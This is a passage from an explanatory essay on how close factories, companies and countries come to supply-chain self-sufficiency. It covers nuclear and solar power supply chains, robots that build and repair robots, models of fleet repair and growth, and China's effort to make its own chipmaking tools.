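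(4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 9.2 kg of natural uranium

The centrifuges use around 350 kilowatt-hours to do this, about a thousandth of the roughly 350,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity that the fuel yields. But a system without centrifuges can't make the fuel. Four companies own nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia's Rosatom has more than 40 per cent of it.

The reactor's pressure vessel is the other obstacle. It has to hold water at more than 300°C and about 150 times atmospheric pressure for decades, while neutrons make the steel more brittle. Manufacturers forge large sections in one piece to minimize welds. The largest ingots weigh about 600 tons and need presses that exert 14,000 tons of force or more. Only a few companies can make the largest forgings, including Japan Steel Works, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility and China First Heavy Industries.

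Canada's CANDU reactors avoid both obstacles because they run on natural uranium and hold the fuel in hundreds of separate pressure tubes instead of one giant vessel. But they need several hundred tons of heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Extracting one ton of heavy water takes at least 5,800 tons of ordinary water. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, and a chemical plant has to remove nearly all the hafnium from the zirconium because hafnium absorbs neutrons. The Magnox design that Ellery chose for the Moon doesn't need enriched fuel either, but it needs very pure graphite.

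These substitutes make closure easier but don't make construction much faster. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, each took about ten years to build, and Chinese builders usually take five to seven. A system that relied on nuclear power would therefore grow slowly even if it could make every part. It would also need a uranium mine, fuel factories and somewhere to keep its radioactive waste.

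### Transformers

Most large power plants also need transformers, because moving a lot of power at low voltage wastes much of it. If a line has resistance R and carries power P at voltage V, the loss is roughly:

loss = R × (P/V)²

Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss by a factor of 100. A transformer raises the voltage using two coils of wire around a steel core, and the ratio of the voltages matches the ratio of the number of turns in each coil. Building the data centre beside the power plant shortens the lines but doesn't remove the need to change the voltage.

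A transformer's core consists of thin sheets of grain-oriented steel, which contains about 3 per cent silicon. Careful rolling and heating line up the steel's crystals so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. About a dozen companies make it, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, found that in the second quarter of 2025 US buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid.

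This shortage is a poor guide to how hard closure would be, because the steel contains no scarce elements and a system could use ordinary silicon steel if it had to. Suppose a 300-megawatt transformer has a 100-ton core that loses 1 watt per kilogram. If ordinary steel tripled that loss, it would rise from 0.03 to 0.1 per cent of the transformer's power. The transformer would need more cooling and probably a larger core, but it would still work well. The system would also have to make insulating paper and oil, and wind the heavy coils, a job factories still do largely by hand.

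### The source closest to closure

Solar power comes closest to material closure. It needs no fuel, and a panel factory can start small and keep making the same few products. Most of a panel's mass is glass, aluminium and silicon, which a system can make from common minerals. A gas or nuclear plant needs fuel, and it also needs either a few parts that are exceptionally difficult to make or a less efficient design that avoids them.

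The remaining imports for a solar supply chain would be light. Each kilowatt of TOPCon panels contains about 10 grams of silver. The batteries in the data-centre example add about 0.4 kg of lithium per kilowatt of panels, and the inverters add a few grams of chips. The panels and batteries together weigh roughly 80 kg per kilowatt, so a supply chain that imported only the silver, lithium and chips would have about 99.5 per cent closure by mass. But it would have to make its own polysilicon, acids, plastic films and diamond wire, and the machines that produce them.

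If those imports stopped, growth would suffer before the power supply did. Existing panels don't use up their silver, and many would still work after 30 years. The inverters and batteries would fail much earlier, probably after about 15 years. A solar-powered system that couldn't make power electronics would then gradually lose the equipment it needs to use the electricity from its panels, even with plenty of them still working.

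## Can robots make and repair robots?

When a solar plant's inverters fail after 15 years, somebody has to replace them. In a system without human workers, robots would have to do that job and many others, so the system would also have to assemble robots, make their parts, and make the machines that make those parts. Factories have automated some of the work at each level, but people still do the rest.

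### What a robot is made of

An industrial arm usually has six joints, and a humanoid has several times as many. By the time Figure, an American company, had delivered about 350 of its Figure 03 humanoids, it had built more than 9,000 actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. That is about 26 per robot, although some may have been spares or meant for unfinished robots.

| Component | Industrial arm | Humanoid | What makes it hard to produce |
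|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | About six | Dozens, many of them very small | Tightly wound copper coils |
| Reducers and screws | Precision reducers in the joints | Small reducers, and roller screws in some designs | Hardened steel shaped to within a few micrometres |
| Bearings | Large and stiff | Small and thin | Very round balls and rollers of almost identical size |
| Magnets | In the motors | In the motors | Rare earths |
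| Sensors | Mainly joint-angle sensors | Also cameras, force sensors and touch sensors | Chips and finely patterned discs |
| Batteries | None for the motors | About 2 kilowatt-hours | Thin, even coatings and very dry air |
| Computers | In a separate cabinet | On board, including an AI processor | A fab |

Most of an arm's mass is metal castings, motors and gears. If a 250 kg arm contained 500 grams of chips and sensors, a factory that imported only those would have 99.8 per cent closure by mass. Closure by value would be much lower, especially if the factory also imported the reducers. In an often-quoted breakdown, reducers account for about 35 per cent of an arm's cost, motors and their drives for 20 per cent and the controller for 15 per cent. In a humanoid, the actuators are usually the largest expense.

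A few companies dominate the supply of precision reducers. Japan's Nabtesco says it has about 60 per cent of the market for reducers in the joints of medium and large industrial robots. Harmonic Drive Systems, also Japanese, has long led in the smaller type common in humanoids, though Chinese competitors have been gaining on it. China makes nearly all the magnets, and Elon Musk said in 2025 that its export controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. Morgan Stanley estimated that year that the parts for an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

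Companies that build more of a robot in-house still have this dependence. Figure designs its own actuators, batteries, sensors, structures and electronics and assembles many of these modules itself, but buys the components from suppliers around the world. The Chinese company Leju has a localization rate of more than 95 per cent for its KuaFu humanoid, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Such rates normally count only what is in the finished robot, so they leave out the machines that made its gears.

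### From a gear to a grinding machine

Motors are most efficient when they turn fast, but a robot's joints have to move slowly and with great force, so each joint needs a reducer. In the type that Harmonic Drive makes, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside. The plug bends the cup so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug moves the cup only a small distance:

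reduction = cup teeth / (ring teeth − cup teeth) = 200 / (202 − 200) = 100

The motor therefore turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. If the shoulder is off by a sixtieth of a degree, a hand one metre away is off by about 0.3 mm, enough to miss a small screw hole. The cup also has to be tough, because it bends twice with every turn of the plug, or 240,000 times an hour at 2,000 turns a minute.

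Some humanoids also use roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. A roller screw has a threaded shaft inside a nut, with threaded rollers between them. The rollers share the load evenly only if all the threads match closely. Heat treatment hardens the steel but distorts it slightly, so the factory has to grind the threads to their final shape afterward. Grinding the nut is especially difficult because the wheel has to fit inside it, on a thin spindle that bends easily.

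A thread-grinding machine needs a precise spindle, straight guideways, motors, position sensors, a computer and screws to move its parts. It also uses up grinding wheels and the diamond tools that reshape them. A measuring machine with its own guideways and position sensors then checks the finished thread.

The precision screws in a grinding machine are made on other grinding machines. This loop can sustain itself once it is running, as can using chips to make chips. If a machine contains three precision screws and takes two hours to grind each one, it can grind the screws for its successor in six hours. The supply chain must also make the successor's other parts, some of which require different machines.

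### Where accuracy comes from

If machines could only copy their own parts, each generation would add errors to those of the last. Toolmakers avoid this with methods that produce an accurate part without a more accurate one to copy. In 1840, the British engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted one such method for making flat metal plates.

A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs another against it and scrapes away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat, because one may bulge where the other is hollow. The worker therefore makes three plates and scrapes them until every pair fits. If a, b and c are the heights of the bulges in the middle of the plates, with a negative number for a hollow, then:

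a + b = 0

b + c = 0

a + c = 0

The first two equations make a and c equal, and the third makes them opposite, so a, b and c must all be zero. The worker also has to turn the plates against one another to find any twist. A flat plate can then serve as the reference for making straight guideways, which keep the tools in better machines moving in a straight line.

A similar trick can find the error in a measuring instrument. If a spirit level reads 5 units on a table and −1 after being turned end to end, the instrument's error is half the sum of the readings, or 2 units. The table's true slope is half the difference, or 3 units.

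Modern machine tools also use software to correct errors. A technician measures a machine's movements with a laser, and the control computer stores a map of the errors and compensates for them. If a machine stops 10 micrometres too far on average, with a random variation of 2 micrometres, software can correct the average error but not the variation. Temperature also causes errors, since a metre of steel expands by about 12 micrometres for every degree Celsius it warms.

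Some makers of the most accurate machine tools still employ people to scrape guideways by hand. An industrial arm that can return to a position to within 0.02 mm can't guide a tool that has to be accurate to 0.002 mm, but it can load parts into a machine that is precise enough.

### What robot factories automate

At FANUC, the Japanese company whose robot-assembling robots Freitas and Merkle described, one of the robots' main jobs is loading machines. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that the company was already using many robots to assemble motors in 1983. By 2014 it had more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories, according to *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014).

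According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots now carry out every step in assembling and testing the company's servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive its motors. They also cast, press and paint parts. FANUC's machining plants can run unattended through nights and weekends. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection.

FANUC also makes some of the machines that make its parts. Its moulding machines produce plastic parts for its motors and controls, and its robot-tended machining plants make parts for more moulding machines. But people still work alongside robots to assemble heavy parts and the spindles that hold cutting tools, and FANUC buys precision reducers from Nabtesco.

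Assembly is easier to relocate than the rest of this network. An analyst quoted by Drives & Controls (2026) thinks a new FANUC plant in the United States may mainly assemble robots rather than manufacture them in full. *Robots make robots in Guangdong* (Qiu, 2023) reports that the German robot maker KUKA and its Chinese partner Midea opened a line in Foshan, China, in 2023 where robots fasten screws on other robots and keep working after the staff go home.

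Humanoid assembly lines can expand quickly. At China's PrimeBOT, daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). That is a doubling about every eight days. Figure took just under 120 days to make the same 24-fold increase, from one robot a day to one an hour. Neither factory had to make its own grinding machines, magnets or chips, so these rates show how fast a factory can add assembly stations when it can buy everything else.

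By August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, about ten times as many as in the second quarter. But parts were misaligned on the assembly line and suppliers struggled to maintain quality at the higher volume, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla used most of the robots internally for testing, training and data collection.

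Humanoids help build other humanoids, but they mostly do the simpler tasks. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can finish a robot every 10 minutes. Its humanoids stack, load and carry goods alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). The factory also uses robot arms and driverless vehicles. According to Qiu's *Automated humanoids production line in place* (2026), Leju and a partner run a line that finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes and automatically delivers parts to its workstations.

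UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to the German research institute MERICS. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought some of these robots for its chip plants, and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. The robots could so eventually help make chips for more robots, though such partnerships have so far been limited to trials.

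Figure also plans to use its humanoids on its own assembly lines. Just over 80 per cent of its robots pass the final tests the first time, so nearly one in five needs further work. Its batteries do much better, at 99.3 per cent. But if a robot had 30 modules that were each that reliable, only about 81 per cent of robots would have no faulty module:

0.993³⁰ ≈ 0.81

Finding and correcting those faults is harder to automate than carrying boxes, because the fault may be different each time.

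### Robots that grow by adding modules

Building robots from identical modules is one way to simplify assembly and repair. For *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link, which weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 cm. Each contains two linear motors, a small computer and batteries, and has a magnet at either end that can attach to other modules from many angles.

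The experiment started with six separate modules on a carpeted track. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat structure. The structure crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh module and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster on a 10-degree slope.

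A person controlled the modules from a keyboard, sometimes by starting programmed movements. The team adjusted the track during 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron, and the operator first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The team also simulated 2,000 runs in which the modules moved at random. The flat structure formed in 44.3 per cent of them, but no tetrahedron formed.

The team tested two kinds of repair. In the first, structures fell off a ledge and broke apart without damaging their modules. The team recorded successful recoveries for three shapes, but several other attempts failed, sometimes because the modules rolled away. In the second, the seven-module robot dropped a "dead" module, which rolled down the slope, and replaced it with another. This took about six minutes. The dropped module wasn't broken. It released itself by retracting its magnets, as the modules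 are programmed to do when their batteries run low, and a jammed motor might have prevented that.

One robot also helped assemble another by reaching through a slot and lifting a flat structure so that it could close into a tetrahedron. The team tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement worked in three of ten attempts.

Wyder and colleagues' definition of robot metabolism allows a robot to receive energy and ready-made modules, but no help from other kinds of machine. People built the modules from commercial parts costing more than $200 each, so the seven-module robot's closure in modules is zero. It scores only about 7 on Chirikjian's measure because it is about seven times as complex as one module.

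*Mechanical Self-replication*, a simulation by Lano (2024), also starts with ready-made parts. Six kinds of machine copy themselves from an essentially unlimited supply of blocks, some of which already move or glue other blocks. Glued blocks can't come apart, so the machines never need repair.

### Repair as a rate

Real robots wear out, and the labour of repairing them limits what a fleet can do. Let h be the hours of repair work that a robot needs for each hour it operates. This should include the work of making spare parts. If robots do all the repairs and the fleet operates for T hours in total, the time left for everything else is:

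hours for other work = (1 − h) × T

If h is 0.1, the fleet spends a tenth of its operating time on repairs. If h is 1, it has no time for anything else, and if h is higher, broken robots pile up. A fleet with an h just below 1 can maintain itself but does little other work. At 0.9, it has to operate for ten hours to do one hour of other work, because the repair robots need repairs too.

To grow, the fleet also has to replace old robots and build additional ones. Suppose that each robot operates for t hours a year and lasts L years, that a new robot takes B robot-hours to build, and that the fleet spends a share s of its spare time on building. The growth rate is then:

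growth rate = s × (1 − h) × t / B − 1/L

If t is 6,000 hours, B is 3,000 hours, s is one-half and L is 5 years, the fleet's growth depends on h as follows:

| Repair hours per operating hour (h) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 years |
| 0.8 | 0 | Never |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | The fleet shrinks |

B is the hardest number to estimate. Figure's factory has more than 150 workstations and can finish one robot an hour. If each workstation had one worker, assembly and testing would take about 150 hours of labour per robot, or 300 if robots did the work at half human speed. B also has to include mining, making the parts, and maintaining and replacing the machines that make them. The 3,000 hours in the example is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher.

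The value of h depends mainly on how often robots fail. If each repair takes 10 robot-hours and the spare parts take another 100 to make, a failure every 2,000 hours gives an h of 110/2,000, or about 0.06. With a failure every 100 hours, h would be 1.1 and the fleet could not maintain itself.

### How often robots fail

Beijing's city government wants humanoids to run for more than 2,000 hours between failures by 2028, according to 程 (2026), in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”*. Its targets also include a lifespan of more than five years, with fewer than 10 per cent of main moving parts and hands failing each year. If that 10 per cent limit applied to each of 26 actuators separately, a robot could still average up to 2.6 actuator failures a year.

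Figure's chief executive said in October 2026 that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days and taken 1.2 million steps. The test was meant to continue until something broke, as Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports. Nine days is 216 hours. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in t hours is:

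probability = e^(−t / average time between failures)

A robot that breaks down every 72 hours on average has about a 5 per cent chance of running for 216 hours without a failure. So even if nothing failed in those 216 hours, one such test can't show that robots are close to the 2,000-hour target. A treadmill also tests the legs much more than the hands, and this robot got its power through a cable.

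Data from workplaces are more useful, but published figures rarely include the number of breakdowns. Digit robots, made by the American company Agility Robotics, have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total across nine customers' sites, according to The Robot Report. They could have failed about 33 times in that time (once every 2,000 hours) or 650 times (once every 100 hours).

In another trial, the Chinese company AGIBOT's G2 robot worked for 140 hours on an electronics line with a success rate of 99.9 per cent, according to IIoT World. If it did one task every 20 seconds, it would have failed about 25 times, or once every five or six hours. Some of those failures might need only a second attempt, while others could stop the line until somebody helped. The success rate doesn't distinguish between them, or show how fast the robot's parts were wearing out.

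The hands are a particular problem. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and one of Tesla's engineers said the robot's custom gears weren't yet reliable enough either. At 20 hours a day, a robot that wore out after a month would provide only 600 hours of work, a fifth of the work needed to build its replacement in the earlier example.

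Better design can lower h. A ball bearing's life is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so halving the load makes it last about eight times as long. But larger bearings add weight, and a robot's hand has little room for them. Parts that are quick to replace also help. Tesla is developing a touch-sensing glove that can be swapped without shutting the robot down, according to Futurism's *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (2026). This would shorten repairs, though the factory would still have to make new gloves.

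For now, people do most of the repairs. Agility charges $8,500 a month for a Digit, including maintenance, and assumes each robot will last five years, according to the investment firm Dynamo. Figure has built a field-service system to manage repairs and recalls. In Japan, the internet company GMO has introduced a "Humanoid Ambulance", a van that carries a human engineer to broken robots (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*).

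Industrial arms are far more reliable. Their makers commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. At 50,000 hours, the same 110-hour repair would give an h of only about 0.002. But these arms are usually bolted to the floor and repeat a few planned movements, so they can't travel to a broken machine and diagnose it. A fleet could use arms for most of its production and a smaller number of mobile robots for repairs. The mobile robots could then have a fairly high h without greatly slowing the fleet's growth, provided they could repair both the arms and one another.

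## How close to self-sufficiency are existing factories, companies and countries?

No factory yet runs on robots that repair and replace one another, but companies and governments have often tried to bring more of their supply chains within a single site, company or country. The most famous attempt at a single site was Ford's River Rouge complex, which covered 1,100 acres and contained about 100 miles of railway. At its height it made its own iron, steel, glass, engines and tyres.

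### River Rouge

Very little of the complex's rubber came from Ford's plantations in Brazil, though Freitas and Merkle write that it came straight from there and credit the complex with nearly 100 per cent closure in car parts. Ford started one plantation, Fordlândia, in 1928 and another, Belterra, in 1934. Wild rubber trees in the Amazon grow far apart, which slows the spread of a fungus called leaf blight. Ford's managers planted the trees close together, and the blight ruined much of the crop.

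In 1942 Ford's plantation at Belterra produced about 750 tons of latex, or 2 per cent of the 38,000 tons a year that Ford had wanted. Ford sold both its plantations to the Brazilian government in 1945 for about $250,000, after spending around $20 million on them. Until the war most of the company's rubber came from Asia, and other companies made most of its tyres. The tyre plant at the Rouge opened only in the late 1930s and closed a few years later, when the US government sent its machinery to the Soviet Union. Rubber is only a few per cent of a car's weight, so a closure ratio by mass would hardly reflect Ford's failure to supply its own.

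Ford also bought many of its machine tools from specialists, such as the Ingersoll Milling Machine Company, and parts and materials from thousands of other suppliers. At its peak the complex employed more than 100,000 people, whose food and clothes came from outside. The ore, timber and coal came from Ford's land in northern Michigan, West Virginia and Kentucky, so the company was closer to self-sufficiency than the factory was. "Nearly 100 per cent" is therefore too high an estimate for the cars and much too high for the factory.

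### Companies that make their own parts

The Chinese carmaker BYD, a modern equivalent, makes its own batteries, motors and power chips. In 2023 analysts at the bank UBS took apart one of its electric cars, the Seal, and estimated that BYD had made about 75 per cent of the components. Like the figure for the Rouge, this covers the car but not the presses, robots and battery machinery that BYD needs to build it.

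Samsung is one of the most integrated chipmakers. It makes memory and processors, packages them, and owns a company, SEMES, that makes cleaning machines and other tools for its fabs. But it buys its EUV scanners from ASML, as every other maker of the most advanced chips does.

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a chipmaking project that Tesla and SpaceX will run together. Fortune (2026) reports that it is supposed to make one type of chip for cars and Optimus robots and another for use in space. Tesla gets its chips from Samsung, TSMC and the American memory maker Micron, and Musk says these companies can't supply as many as Tesla needs.

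The first step is a research fab at Tesla's factory in Austin. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026), it will cost about $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month. The largest commercial fabs each process around 100,000 a month, so at 3,000 the research fab would have about 3 per cent of the output of one such fab. According to Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, a much bigger plant is planned for rural Texas, with an initial budget of $16.8 billion. Peddie says small-batch production of Tesla's AI5 chip will start in late 2026 or early 2027.

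These dates are plans, and Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) points out that Musk has no background in chip production and has often promised too much too soon. Even if Terafab is on schedule, it will bring only one stage of the supply chain in-house. It will license its manufacturing process from Intel, so some of the information it needs will also come from outside. A fab also needs wafers, resists, scanners and etchers, and making those would take several more industries.

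AI companies have got further with power plants. Gas turbines already generate electricity next to the Stargate site in Abilene and next to the Memphis data centres of Musk's AI company, xAI. Terafab will also run on natural gas, which Peddie finds odd because Tesla has its own clean-energy business. A company with its own power plant no longer has to buy electricity, but it still has to buy turbines, spare blades and gas. None of these companies builds its own turbines, though doing so would bring them much closer to closure.

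### The United States, China and the European Union

For countries, the best available measure is total import content, which includes the imports used to make local parts. Statisticians usually publish it for exports, as the share of export value that comes from other countries. It shows how much a country's production depends on imports, but it leaves out finished goods the country imports for its own use.

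Large economies have the lowest shares of foreign content in their exports. The OECD's *Global value chain repositioning* estimates that in 2024 this share was about 8 per cent for the US and 22 per cent for Germany. These figures cover all exports, and those of the US include a lot of farm produce, fuel and services, which need few foreign parts.

Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) traced the manufactured inputs of US industries in 2018 through every level of supplier. Foreign factories made 16.8 per cent of the machinery industry's inputs, and about 10 of those percentage points came through suppliers' purchases. Counting only the industry's direct purchases would therefore miss more than half of its dependence on imports.

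The United States makes only a narrow range of electronics, and those products need relatively few purchased inputs. The foreign share for electronics was therefore only 9.5 per cent, which doesn't show that the country is closer to closure in electronics than in machinery. When Baldwin and colleagues counted only the inputs that US electronics makers bought directly from other manufacturers, 45 per cent came from abroad. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly, and neither includes the phones and servers that Americans buy ready-made from Asia.

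Figures for the whole economy have the same problem. US producers account for 88 per cent of the value of US final consumption, according to *The United States remains China’s top final export destination* (2025), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. But much of this consumption is services such as health care and housing, so the figure is weak evidence of whether a country can make a lathe.

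China has become less dependent on imports. Stanford SCCEI's *From Made in China to Made by China*, which summarizes a study by Cai, Wang and Wei, reports that the domestic share of the value of China's exports rose from 66 per cent in 2007 to 76 per cent in 2020. The share rose by 13 percentage points in electronics and 12 in machinery. ITIF (2022), an American think tank, cites OECD data in which the foreign share of China's electronics exports fell from 34.9 to 27.1 per cent.

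Most of the overall rise came from a change in what China exports. Goods assembled from imported parts for resale abroad fell from 41 per cent of its exports in 2007 to 23 per cent in 2020. The domestic share of these assembled goods stayed at 39 to 40 per cent. If only the proportion of assembled goods had changed, the overall domestic share would still have risen to about 74 per cent. A country can thus raise its measured closure by giving up its most import-dependent work, without learning to make any new parts.

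China still imported $630 billion of electronic components in 2023, more than the United States, the EU and Singapore combined, according to the Global Electronics Association. Many of these go into products that it then exports.

The EU depends more on imported inputs. *The increasing role of services in the EU's integration* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) reports that imported inputs account for 35 per cent of the value of EU exports, up from 32.3 per cent. If that includes inputs that member states buy from one another, the share from outside the Union is lower. China supplies around 18 to 27 per cent of the foreign value in the cars, machinery and electronics that the EU sells to the United States, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. If a quarter of a machine's value were foreign and a fifth of that were Chinese, China would account for 5 per cent of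 the machine's value.

Researchers disagree about whether major economies are becoming more self-sufficient. RIGVC UIBE (2026), a report from a Beijing university, finds that China, the United States and the EU have all reduced their dependence on foreign value in what they consume. But Los, in *Dependencies in Global Value Chains*, finds that Europe's dependence on the rest of the world kept rising until at least 2022, including in electronics. The two studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

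The OECD's *Trends in Global Value Chains* suggests another reason such findings can conflict. Between 2019 and 2024, the foreign share of exports rose in China, Japan, the United States and the EU because these economies made more of the products, or used more of the methods, that need foreign inputs. Changes in where producers bought their inputs lowered the share in all four, but not by enough to offset this.

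### China's chipmaking tools

China's attempt to replace foreign chipmaking tools is the largest current test of whether a country can deliberately close a difficult supply gap. The market research company Yole Group estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip tools rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 23.2 per cent in 2025, and projects 39 per cent by 2030. Other estimates for 2025 are higher. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites a figure of 35 per cent from China's industry association, above the official target of 30 per cent. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites a Deloitte China white paper that also puts the figure above 35 per cent.

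One possible reason for the gap between 23 and 35 per cent is that some counts measure spending and others measure the number of machines. Suppose a fab buys 35 Chinese tools at $3 million each and 65 foreign ones at $6 million each. The Chinese share is then 35 per cent by number but 21 per cent by value.

Chinese tools probably make up a smaller share of the equipment already in the fabs, because older purchases were mostly foreign. If Chinese fabs had spent the same amount every year and the domestic share had risen steadily from 8 to 23.2 per cent, Chinese tools would make up about 16 per cent of everything they bought in those five years. A Chinese etcher also counts as fully Chinese in these shares even if its pumps, valves and power supplies are imported.

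Progress varies widely by type of tool. The industry association puts the domestic share above 40 per cent in etching and in depositing thin films. Chinese companies have also made progress in cleaning and polishing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that their market share rose by eight percentage points in both polishing and dry etching between 2019 and 2024, but that lithography remains a critical constraint.

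China's main scanner maker, SMEE, sells machines that use mercury lamps, and these have begun to replace foreign ones. Its more advanced scanner prints with 193-nanometre light through water and is meant for 28-nanometre chips. According to TrendForce, it was still undergoing verification in February 2026. Even if it passes, a fab also needs it to work reliably for years.

China is further from making its own EUV scanners. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if the prototype succeeded, China would still have to replace the foreign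 parts and build many more scanners to reach closure.

Index.vn cites Chinese industry sources as saying that nearly every type of chipmaking tool, material and component now has a domestic version, though these are not yet as durable, reliable or capable as foreign ones. By this account, China is nominally close to qualitative closure. But if a domestic pump fails three times as often as an imported one, a fab needs three times as many replacements and loses wafers whenever the pump stops. The Netherlands and Japan remain major suppliers of the tools China still imports, and Malaysia and Singapore have gained share.

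TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies a further obstacle: toolmakers improve their machines by studying how they perform in advanced fabs, but a fab with good foreign tools risks losing chips if it tries unproven ones. China's government has tried to overcome this with a rule that chipmakers adding capacity must buy more than half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. It wants the domestic share to reach 70 per cent for older kinds of chip by 2027.

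### What regional self-sufficiency in chips would cost

The most widely quoted cost estimate comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report by BCG and the US chip industry's trade association. Building a complete chip supply chain in every major region would have cost an extra $900 billion to $1.2 trillion, and running them all would have cost an extra $45 billion to $125 billion a year. The industry's total profits in 2019 were $126 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, so the higher running cost would have consumed almost all of them. If companies had passed the costs on, chip prices would have risen by 35 to 65 per cent.

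The estimate assumes that each region needs only enough chips to meet its 2019 demand. MUFG (2022), a Japanese bank, explains that the range depends on how many local companies a region would need at each stage of production. With only one company per stage, a region would spend less but have no second supplier if that company failed.

BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) estimates that global trade makes chips 25 to 40 per cent cheaper. This restates the earlier estimate that self-sufficiency would raise prices by 35 to 65 per cent, so it isn't independent evidence. Reversing a 35 per cent price rise takes a 26 per cent fall, and reversing a 65 per cent rise takes a 39 per cent fall. The figures also predate most of the AI boom. World chip sales grew from about $410 billion in 2019 to nearly $800 billion in 2025, so self-sufficiency would probably cost far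 more today.

On the other hand, the trillion dollars pays for several supply chains, and a closed system would need only one. Terafab's opening budget of $16.8 billion is less than 2 per cent of the total, which suggests how much of the supply chain lies outside a fab. The estimate also depends on money being able to buy missing abilities. In 2024 BCG counted more than 50 steps at which one region had over 65 per cent of the world market, and China's long effort in lithography shows that some abilities take many years to copy.

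| Boundary | Closure so far | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| One site: River Rouge | Most stages of car production, but no reliable percentage | Rubber, many machine tools, goods from thousands of suppliers |
| One company: BYD | About 75% of one car's components | Much of the production machinery |
| One company: Tesla | Own chip designs; the chip plants are still a plan | Chips, memory, chipmaking tools |
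| United States | 92% of the value of exports (2024); 83% of manufactured inputs in machinery (2018) | Most finished electronics, several minerals |
| China | 76% of the value of exports (2020); about 73% in electronics | Electronic components, advanced chips |
| China, chipmaking tools only | 23–35% (2025) | Advanced lithography |
| European Union | About 65% of the value of exports | Electronics, fuels, many minerals |
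| World | 100% | None |

### Price and ability

Most of these percentages measure what people chose to buy, and countries often import things they could make. If a US factory can make a bearing for $11 and a Chinese one sells it for $10, the buyer will probably import it. The statistics then show no US closure in that bearing, although the US could make it for only a dollar more. Ford gave up most of its integration for similar reasons. It sold the Rouge's steelworks in 1989, although it had long been able to make its own steel.

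Distance and size affect the figures too. Baldwin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that trade between two countries halves when the distance between them doubles. The United States is huge and far from most other large economies, so it buys mostly from itself. Dutch factories have many foreign suppliers within a few hours' drive. If the Netherlands were more remote, its measured closure would be higher even if it had no additional manufacturing skills.

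Price changes can also move the figures even when physical inputs stay the same. If a product contains $80 of domestic inputs and $20 of imported oil, its import content is 20 per cent. If the price of oil halves, import content falls to 11 per cent, although the factory uses as much oil as before. The foreign share of China's exports fell by 3.3 percentage points between 2011 and 2024 at current prices, but by only 1.8 points once the OECD removed the effect of price changes.

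A country's response to losing an import is a better test of its ability. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from about 90 per cent of its natural rubber. The United States had made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, so its measured closure in rubber was close to zero. By 1945 it was making around 800,000 tons a year, using a large oil and chemical industry where most of the necessary processes were already known. Heavy truck and aircraft tyres still needed some natural rubber.

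## How many people would still be needed, and could AI replace them?

The United States built a synthetic rubber industry in a few years partly because it had enough chemists, welders and plant operators. A system that has to run without such people must supply their labour and knowledge itself, along with its other inputs, such as chips and acid.

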